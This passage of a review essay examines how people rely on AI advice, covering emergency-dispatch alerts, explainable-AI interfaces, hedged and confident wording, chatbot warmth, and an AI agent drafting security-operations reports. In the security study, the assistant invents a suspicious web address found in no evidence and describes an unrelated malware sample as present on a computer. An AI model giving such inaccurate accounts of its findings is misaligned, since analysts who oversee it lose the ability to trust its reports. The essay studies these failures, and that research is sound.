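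The trial used the same alert throughout, so it can't show whether different wording, giving reasons or stating a level of confidence would have changed the result. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given dispatchers more training, and recommended making the software more specific so that its alerts would be more relevant.

### A Swedish trial of stated confidence

A later trial came closer to testing the information an alert gives the dispatcher. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish dispatch centres at moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In half of the cases, chosen at random, software then marked the patient it rated at highest risk, in red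 if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs that staff measured later, in 68.3% of 660 situations with the mark and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choice would have picked the sickest patient 55.7% of the time. The result was barely significant (*P* = .047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant.

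The mark influenced dispatchers' decisions. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they saw the mark, compared with 54.0% when they did not. The mark's colour, which showed whether confidence was high or low, had almost no effect. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the high-confidence marks and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones, even though the marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

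This is a counterexample to the traffic light that accompanied ChatGPT's recommendations to physicians. Both cues contained real information about the likely quality of the advice, but the physicians also had other cues. The Swedish colours may have been too subtle. Both colours still pointed to the same patient, and a dispatcher with no strong preference would have had little reason to reject even an orange mark.

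The Swedish dispatchers also asked for the advice, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared unprompted during a conversation. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons in which the same patients were compared again before any ambulance left, and 200 of those had first been assigned to the group without the mark. The researchers suspect that dispatchers repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing the score. The dispatchers at the two sites also faced different decisions. Those in Copenhagen were already good at recognising the arrests in the trial, while the Swedish dispatchers compared patients only slightly better than chance without help.

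### AI in emergency dispatch since the trial

Prospective tests like these are still uncommon. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 review, found one randomised trial of software for recognising cardiac arrest during calls. Strokes are also rare among calls, which makes them similarly hard to identify. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* describes speech software that raised sensitivity from 52.7% to 63.0% and positive predictive value from 17.1% to 24.9%, so about three in four of its alerts would still be false.

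*Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes newer software that suggests follow-up questions a dispatcher might otherwise miss and then writes the case notes. These questions give the dispatcher a way to check the suspicion, whereas dispatchers who received the Copenhagen alert had to rely on the protocol for that.

Call centres are adopting AI faster than researchers are testing it. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. Respondents wanted centres to use AI first for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

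In December 2023, Seattle's fire department began using software from Corti, a Danish company, on all medical emergency calls without telling the public (Constantin 2026, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and that experts have called for the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

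Accents matter for how much a dispatcher can trust both an alert and the absence of one. The Copenhagen software used a Danish language model and had limitations with callers who spoke a dialect, had an accent or did not speak Danish, according to Hildt. If it detects fewer of the arrests in those calls, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that the patient is not in cardiac arrest, but the dispatcher sees the same screen as on any other call without an alert.

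## Chat assistant against dashboard in checking drone intrusion alerts

The Copenhagen alert gave dispatchers no reasons. Designers can supply reasons with charts on a dashboard or a chatbot that explains the evidence. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for people checking alerts about attacks on drones. It reports that people with the chatbot agreed with the detector most often and were the least likely to keep a correct judgement when the detector was wrong. The result is plausible, but most of the figures behind it also appear in an earlier article about loan applications, so the drone experiment adds little new evidence.

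### Twenty alerts and three interfaces

Drones communicate over open radio links, which attackers can flood with traffic or use to send false or recorded messages. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of such attacks in the network traffic and the drone's movements. Nguyen and colleagues trained a detector that classified about 81% of its test samples correctly. They picked 20 of its alerts, 14 right and six wrong, and asked 57 people to judge whether each alert was reliable and what had caused it.

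A third of the participants saw only the detector's verdict. Another third also had a dashboard. Its separate panels showed how each measurement generally affects the verdict, which measurements counted most for this alert, what would have changed the verdict, and what the verdict would be if the participant altered a value. The rest typed questions to a chatbot built on the language model Llama 3.1, which ran the same analyses and described the results in sentences.

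The chatbot and the dashboard offered the same evidence. Besides differing in tone, the chatbot chose which analysis to run, condensed charts into prose and suggested questions to ask.

The researchers deliberately made the detector's stated confidence useless for judging its verdicts. Some wrong verdicts came with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, so participants had to examine the explanations. The experiment therefore can't show how people would use a confidence figure that matched how often the detector was right.

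All participants had some experience with AI or machine learning, but none worked as a drone operator. They also reviewed the alerts after the event. An operator with a drone in the air would have less time to question a chatbot and more to lose from a wrong answer.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Participants judged each alert before and after using their interface. This lets researchers separate people who followed the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Two measures use the cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first:

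- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice. Suppose a participant starts out wrong on five alerts that the detector has right, and changes her mind on two of them. She scores 2/5, or 0.40.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who began right kept their answer against wrong advice. If she starts out right on four alerts that the detector has wrong, and sticks to her answer on one, she scores 1/4, or 0.25.

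An ideal user would score 1 on both measures. She made commission errors on the three alerts where she gave up a right answer. The physicians in the skin disease experiment scored 0.646 on the second measure.

Both measures ignore cases in which the person and the machine agree from the start. Raees and Papangelis note in their review that a person who starts with the same wrong answer as the machine and keeps it has made a mistake that affects neither measure. The measures also require a first answer, which monitoring operators often don't have, because the alert is usually what draws their attention to the problem. People who have committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than an operator who sees the machine's answer first.

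### Results that match another experiment

| | Bare verdict | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Began wrong, switched to correct advice | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Began right, kept the answer against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final answer was correct | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On these figures, showing only the verdict preserved independent judgement best but gave the lowest accuracy. Both can be true because the detector was usually right. Accepting all 20 verdicts without looking would have given an accuracy of 0.70. The verdict-only group scored lower than that, the chatbot group about the same, and the dashboard group slightly higher.

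Trust ratings barely differed between the interfaces, at 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard. Participants found the chatbot a little more useful (4.10 against 3.90).

The table should not count as new evidence, however, because He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had already published nearly all of it in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI). Every average, standard deviation and test statistic that Nguyen and colleagues give for these measures is identical to one in the earlier article, except the accuracy averages for the dashboard and the chatbot, which were 0.65 and 0.63 in the earlier article. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite that article.

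Coincidence is not a credible explanation for the match. Both articles give *H* = 38.26 for self-reliance, but the size of a test statistic depends on the number of participants. The drone experiment had 57, while He and colleagues' earlier loan experiment had 306 in five groups. *H* comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and compares the groups. Dividing it by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups. For the drone experiment, that share would be 68%, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 18%. For the loan experiment, the two calculations give 12.5% and 12.4%. Small differences are normal because the first calculation uses ranks and the second uses raw scores, but the statistic clearly fits the loan experiment and not the drone one.

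The match also affects the claim that explanations improved accuracy. The study by He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between its five groups (*P* = .059). Nguyen and colleagues give the same test statistic, but with three groups it yields a significant result (*P* = .011). The duplication may be an honest mistake in preparing the article, but readers can't tell which of the behavioural figures, if any, came from people checking drone alerts.

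### The loan experiment

He and colleagues' own experiment is a sounder basis for comparing chat with a dashboard. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and 77.5% had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income and loan size. Participants then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answers.

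One group received the advice alone and another had a dashboard. Two groups chose questions from menus in a simple chatbot, which also prompted one of these groups to look at the factors they had based their first decision on. The last group could type any question to a chatbot powered by the language model GPT-4.

| | Kept right answer against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice | Accuracy | Average time |
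|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 62 min |

People with the GPT-4 chatbot took nearly three times as long as those with the advice alone and were hardly more accurate. They were also significantly less self-reliant than people with the dashboard, whereas people with the menu chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard group. Fluent, free-form answers may therefore have weakened independent judgement more than the conversational format did. The evidence is weak, because the GPT-4 and menu chatbot groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group later, outside their registered plan.

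Since each decision had only two possible answers, the published agreement and accuracy figures are enough to calculate how often each group ended up accepting right and wrong advice. If *a* is the share of final answers that agreed with the AI, *c* is the share that were correct, and 0.3 is the share of the AI's advice that was wrong, then people accepted right advice in (*a* + *c* − 0.3) / 2 of all decisions.

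| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Accuracy still rose slightly because correct advice was more than twice as common. The GPT-4 group accepted incorrect advice more readily than correct advice, perhaps because the AI's three mistakes looked convincing.

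He and colleagues suggest that people had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they felt they understood the AI better than they did. This is supported by how people answered when asked which facts mattered most. Those with the GPT-4 chatbot matched the AI's actual priorities less well than people with any other interface. But their trust ratings tended to be lower than those for the dashboard, though not significantly, so trust questionnaires alone would not have revealed the problem.

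Experiments of this kind rarely involve people doing their own jobs. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or paid online workers, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation.

### Longer answers

Other experiments have changed one feature of a language model's answer at a time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how an answer's length and stated certainty affected the judgments of 301 lay people in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most people had to judge by the explanation.

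The researchers used AUC to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the wording of the explanations did not convey.

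In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones, or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the bare statements about nine. Longer answers made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference.

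This is a reason for operators to be wary of adding explanatory text to terse alerts, but expertise could change the result. An engineer may notice a false step in a long explanation of a pump failure, whereas participants who knew little about the subject could mostly judge only whether it sounded thorough. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, were also old.

### "I'm not sure, but"

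People respond strongly to stated certainty. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
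| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small changes in wording can evidently matter, though the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be partly due to chance. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 people judged each phrase.

An early experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared personal with impersonal hedging. In it, 404 online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, which was right on four. For some participants, half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", and for others with one like "It's not clear, but". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

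| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The personal hedge significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedging. The impersonal hedge had smaller, non-significant effects. A direct comparison of the two hedges found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that the personal wording works better.

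The two wordings did lead people to explain the AI's uncertainty differently. When asked about it, 20.7% of those who saw the personal version blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal one. People who saw the impersonal version more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. In a control room, an operator who suspects the machine should check the sensor, while one who thinks the situation is ambiguous should look for more evidence about the plant.

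The personal hedge also made people less willing to use the AI again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedging and 3.36 with the impersonal hedge.

Hedging did not remove the harm of wrong answers. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, 64.7% of people without the AI answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of those who saw its unhedged answers. People who saw hedged answers did better than those who saw unhedged ones, but still much worse than those without the AI.

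Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped because this AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people more cautious was useful. If a system were right 95 times in 100, random hedging would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

### Hedges that mark the right answers

A hedge, like an alarm, warns of a possible error, so its value depends on how often it appears in the right place. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people judged the model's accuracy and distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. The researchers did not test the matched wording on new participants.

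*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a live test of two ways of placing hedges. In one version, the researchers placed hedges on exactly the 36 turns in which the AI was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In the other, the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty and marked 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, which in alarm terms is a positive predictive value of 69%. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points for the wrong turns marked and about 18 for correct turns. Neither change was significant, and people were no better at telling right from wrong than without hedges.

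The researchers' hedges were a perfect signal of error, like the meaningful voice in the periscope experiment, but the AI's own hedges were much less useful.

Recent reviews raise doubts about how well language models signal their own uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models' expressions of certainty do not reliably reflect their underlying certainty and can differ from what people take them to mean. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is a concern for high-stakes work.

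Much of this research tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. Training can also help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that one group used fine-tuning to make models' hedging better match their uncertainty.

In ordinary conversations, a chatbot's stated uncertainty seems only modestly related to how users respond. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. Hedged answers tended to draw both reactions, requests for support slightly more than disputes. The study was not an experiment, and chatbots may hedge more on answers that users would have questioned anyway. The records also don't show whether users checked an answer elsewhere.

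Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. A phrase like "according to the official notice" may make an answer more convincing, but an operator can't check the answer without the notice.

### Warm and machine-like assistants

A chatbot's warm tone could affect how much people rely on it, even if the tone doesn't indicate how certain its answers are. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people recruited online six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which single animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look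 up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth did not change how much they checked or their overall accuracy. Checking depended mostly on the person, as some participants looked up every answer and others never did. Those who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but ordinary web search was not linked to higher accuracy. People chose their own sources, so the second AI may not have caused the difference.

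*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same three researchers, found a different result. In that experiment, an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against experts about the budget for a fictional flood barrier. The warm version praised the user's question and added emojis. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive than the neutral version, measured by how far people's confidence in the experts shifted, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. The two experiments are hard to compare because the budget question had no right answer. Emojis may also have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk.

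In that experiment, participants who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more. Knowledge of AI may therefore not protect people, and the experience with AI that Nguyen and colleagues required of their participants may have done little to make them cautious.

Expertise in the subject may matter more. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested more and less humanlike versions of a financial adviser on 1,256 people. Overall, those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more, and so saw less risk in its recommendations. But among people with high financial knowledge, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that a machine-like style can seem more professional in fields such as finance. If trained operators react similarly, a humanlike manner could make them more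 cautious, even though it would reassure a member of the public. However, the experiment measured how risky the advice seemed, not whether anyone followed it.

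## An AI assistant in a university security operations centre

Security analysts at a large university used a language model on real alerts and signed the resulting reports, so they had more at stake than most participants in the chatbot experiments. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's drafts with the reports the analysts filed. The analysts kept most of the text but changed a third of the verdicts, nearly always to less serious ones.

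### Sorting alerts and signing reports

A security operations centre watches an organisation's network for intruders. Software compares network traffic with known signs of attack and opens a ticket when something matches. Most tickets turn out to concern harmless activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 of the daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

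An analyst still has to investigate each ticket, decide whether it shows an attack and file a report, and spends much of that time copying details between systems that don't share data. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou from earlier in 2026, describes an alert about a computer that had contacted a suspicious server. To close such a ticket, the analyst has to find the traffic in the logs and look up the server on VirusTotal, a website that pools the results of dozens of security scanners. The analyst then works out which device was using the internal address at that moment, and who owns it. In this case 17 of 95 scanners flagged the server's domain name, but none flagged its numerical address, so an analyst who checked only the address might have missed the threat.

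Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in the university's centre during a 14-month study and built an assistant to do this collecting. The assistant was an AI agent, a language model that could choose which systems to query and query them itself. It drafted a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the supporting evidence. It could read the centre's systems but not change them, so a wrong draft could cause harm only through an analyst's action or inaction. The model was small enough to run on the centre's own hardware, and a stronger one would probably have made fewer mistakes.

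Most of the centre's analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. For the last four months, managers let the more experienced ones use the assistant on any ticket they chose. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets the researchers examined, and three of the six handled 100 of those.

### What the analysts kept

The analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in the final report on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%).

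The analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to write their own report. Banstola and colleagues scored how closely each filed report matched its draft. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because both texts named the same addresses and devices. Fifty-nine tickets scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and only 21 fell in between. Perhaps analysts who doubted one part of a draft found it quicker to start again than to check every other part before reusing it.

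A ticket can score high even when the analyst has made an important change to the draft. On 20 tickets, analysts pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation, and the median score for these was 97.9%. Replacing "isolate this computer" with "no action needed" changes what happens to the computer but alters only a few words of a long report.

The table divides the tickets by the assistant's verdict. The numbers of benign and malicious verdicts kept follow from the published totals.

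| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 (none to remove) |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |
| All | 108 | 72 | 34 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. They did not overturn any of the 38 benign verdicts. Good analysts might produce this pattern because most alerts are harmless, but analysts who never questioned a draft that called an alert benign would produce it too. Accepting a wrong benign verdict would mean missing an attack, and nobody outside the study re-examined the tickets to check whether this had happened.

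The assistant labelled seven tickets malicious that the analyst labelled benign. Banstola and colleagues count only one of these as a clear mistake by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware also contacts such websites, and the alert linked to one such malware sample as background reading. The assistant's draft described the sample as if it were on the computer.

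The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched an attack pattern. The draft labelled the traffic malicious, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign because nothing had got through. Both positions are defensible, since a blocked attack is still an attack but, like a nuisance alarm, may not require anyone to act.

### How analysts read "uncertain"

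Analysts removed the recommended action from 24 of the 40 uncertain drafts (60%), compared with 10 of the 30 malicious ones (33%). They deleted the assistant's statement of doubt on 26 of the uncertain tickets and closed those tickets as benign.

Analysts still used the rest of the assistant's draft when it expressed doubt. When only the analyst or only the assistant was uncertain, the median similarity score was 96.4%, close to the 97.4% when they agreed. It fell to 67.9% when one said malicious and the other benign. In controlled tests, by contrast, hedging made people less willing to accept an AI's answer. These analysts seem to have taken "uncertain" to mean that the decision was theirs, and they used the assistant's evidence to make it.

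When an analyst deletes the doubt, anyone who reads the ticket later sees a confident finding and can't tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt first. Adding a short reason, such as "owner confirmed this is a class project", would make that clear.

Fifteen of the 26 deletions involved the same alert about Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel lets people on the internet reach a program on a private computer. Cloudflare, an internet services company, gives these tunnels default web addresses made of four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. The alert appears whenever a computer on the network contacts such an address. Tunnels have legitimate uses, but attackers also use them to control computers they have broken into.

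The alert's wording was close to literal. It contained a notice that the traffic matched a pattern of addresses, a note that attackers sometimes use such addresses, and a request for the analyst to confirm that the traffic was legitimate. The assistant could look for the device and its owner, but it had no information about whether tunnels were normal on this network. The analysts knew that students ran their own devices there and that a student setting up a tunnel was unremarkable, so the evidence pointed to a harmless explanation. In a bank's payments department, where nobody should be running a tunnel, the same evidence might justify disconnecting the computer.

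Local knowledge can also make an analyst too confident. An attacker controlling a student's laptop through a tunnel would trigger the same alert, and an analyst who had already closed a dozen such alerts might close that one too. One analyst told the assistant to "change the report to block trycloudflare", so the analysts may not have agreed on how much risk these tunnels posed. The 15 tickets are better seen as one repeated judgement than as 15 separate decisions to overrule a hedge.

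Other centres have met the same gap in local knowledge. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager's language model had no information about the backup schedule, so it kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

### Why analysts wanted screenshots

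The first version of the assistant reported its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they used the assistant on only three tickets. The researchers then changed the assistant to also open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot, as analysts did in their own reports.

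Banstola and colleagues argue that the screenshots made the evidence easy to verify. A language model can invent a lookup result that reads just like a real one, but it could not have faked the screenshots, because a separate program took them and the model could produce only text. The worry about invention was reasonable, since on one tunnel ticket the assistant named a suspicious web address that had the expected four-word form but appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

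*Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Looking at a screenshot takes seconds, whereas repeating a lookup means opening another system and re-entering the details.

The comparison of reports before and after the change is weak evidence for this explanation. The median similarity score rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but only three tickets came before the change, so the first median is the score of a single ticket. One of the other two already scored at least 95%. The growth in use is stronger evidence. Analysts used the assistant on 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. But they were also gaining experience with it and adapting it to their work, and no comparison group continued without screenshots.

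Convenience could explain part of the growth. The analysts always attached screenshots to their reports, so a draft without them was incomplete even if they trusted it. After the change, they kept at least some of the assistant's screenshots on 95 of 105 tickets. That figure doesn't show whether they examined the images or just needed them to complete their reports.

A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. In the malware case, the assistant searched VirusTotal for the sample mentioned in the alert's background reading. The page it found was real but had no bearing on the computer in question. The researchers had seen a similar problem when they tested an earlier version themselves. An alert warned of a possible database attack using the REVERSE command, and the assistant judged it malicious based on the alert and the VirusTotal results. When the analyst told it to examine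 the traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in the file name. A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have made the assistant's mistaken first report more convincing.

### Rewriting the assistant's instructions

Analysts rarely argued with the assistant about a draft. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent no further message after starting the investigation. Some instead changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of the checks, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Analysts could save several versions and choose one for each ticket.

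Partway through, the researchers also added a revised version of the standard instructions that changed only the layout of the report.

| Instructions used | Tickets | Median similarity to the draft | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Researchers' new layout | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they shaped it, but the scores alone don't establish this. Analysts have less to edit when the assistant already uses their preferred headings and level of detail, even if they trust it no more than before. The result for the new layout supports this simpler explanation, since the reasoning and the tools had not changed. Analysts who wrote instructions may also have been the most enthusiastic from the start.

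The analysts' comments show that some came to depend on the assistant. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant), and three asked when it would be available again after maintenance. These comments are better evidence of reliance than of trust, because an analyst might depend on a tool for its speed while doubting its verdicts.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, observed something similar during six months in a company's security centre. They built a tool that wrote database searches for analysts. At first it relied mainly on examples from a supplier's website and filled in generic or invented values, and analysts complained. The researchers then let analysts paste in the log behind an alert and added examples from the analysts'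 own work. Analysts used the tool more after these changes. They treated its output as provisional and considered whether they could follow it, whether it was consistent and whether it saved more effort than checking it required. The two studies share some researchers and much of their method, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

Letting analysts write the instructions also creates a risk. Some analysts at the university stopped looking up external addresses once they had found a plausible harmless explanation for the traffic. If an analyst wrote this habit into the instructions, the assistant would skip the same lookups when preparing its drafts. Its agreement with the analyst would then be weak evidence that the analyst was right, just as the agreement between the Royal Majesty's chart and radar map was weak evidence of the ship's position.

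### Time saved and time to check

The measured times include the assistant's work and any interruptions. One frequent user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand. Another had a median of 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, which is not a clear saving because that analyst had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. All three said the assistant saved them time.

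The researchers had earlier timed themselves on eight tickets, doing each one both by hand and with the assistant. The assistant cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand, but by only 4% on the four they first did with the assistant. What they learned about a ticket the first time helped them the second time, whichever method they used. Over all eight tickets, the assistant cut the time by 36%. One analyst in the field study said the time saved made it possible to look more deeply at each ticket, but the records can't show how much of that time went into checking.

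### What analysts ask a chatbot

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used it as a chatbot rather than an agent. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, usually what a command did. Analysts asked for help with writing in 22% of queries and for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

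Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and suggest that tools for investigating alerts should by default show evidence without a verdict. The university study offers some support, because analysts there kept the assistant's content more often than its judgement. But the eSentire analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the company's security systems and they were not allowed to give it confidential data. Its explanations could also imply a verdict, since they often pointed out suspicious behaviour in a command, and this may have been all the analyst wanted to know.

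Use was uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries. Thirteen analysts stopped using the assistant within two months, most without any sign of frustration. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request, while two longer-term users continued despite apparent errors. The reason for this difference isn't clear from the logs. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked on the project, describes a planned follow-up that will use two years of data and also examine analysts' own accounts.

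### The fear of missed attacks

The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models, ahead of invented information. Their main fear was that an analyst would believe a wrong answer and miss an attack. One manager described how over-reliance could develop gradually. Because the model works well, analysts skip a review to make their work easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same kind of complacency in their flight simulations.

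A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output. Interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue and convincing explanations, and said analysts could feel less accountable when an AI shared the decision. These opinions can't show how often over-reliance leads analysts to miss an attack. The interviewers had also included over-reliance in a list of five risks for interviewees to rate, which may have made them think of it more readily.

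Many wanted models to show their reasoning and sources so that analysts could check them. Others doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and a model can generate persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer.

A majority thought models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university's assistant already leaned that way, judging by how often analysts downgraded its verdicts. This caution helps only if analysts treat an "uncertain" verdict as a reason to look more closely. An analyst who learns that uncertain drafts nearly always turn out harmless may start closing them without reading the evidence.

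Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the worry about over-reliance, since the analysts edited verdicts and caught the invented web address. But we can't infer from the errors the analysts caught how many they missed. The conditions also encouraged care, because the users were experienced volunteers who picked their own tickets and knew the system was experimental, and its builders were available to answer questions. The builders also analysed the results, which could have biased their interpretation, although they relied partly on logs and filed reports.

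They suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets to measure the assistant's accuracy. The 38 benign verdicts would be a good place to start, because if the assistant and the analyst both missed an attack, their reports would agree and no one reading the file would have a reason to look again.
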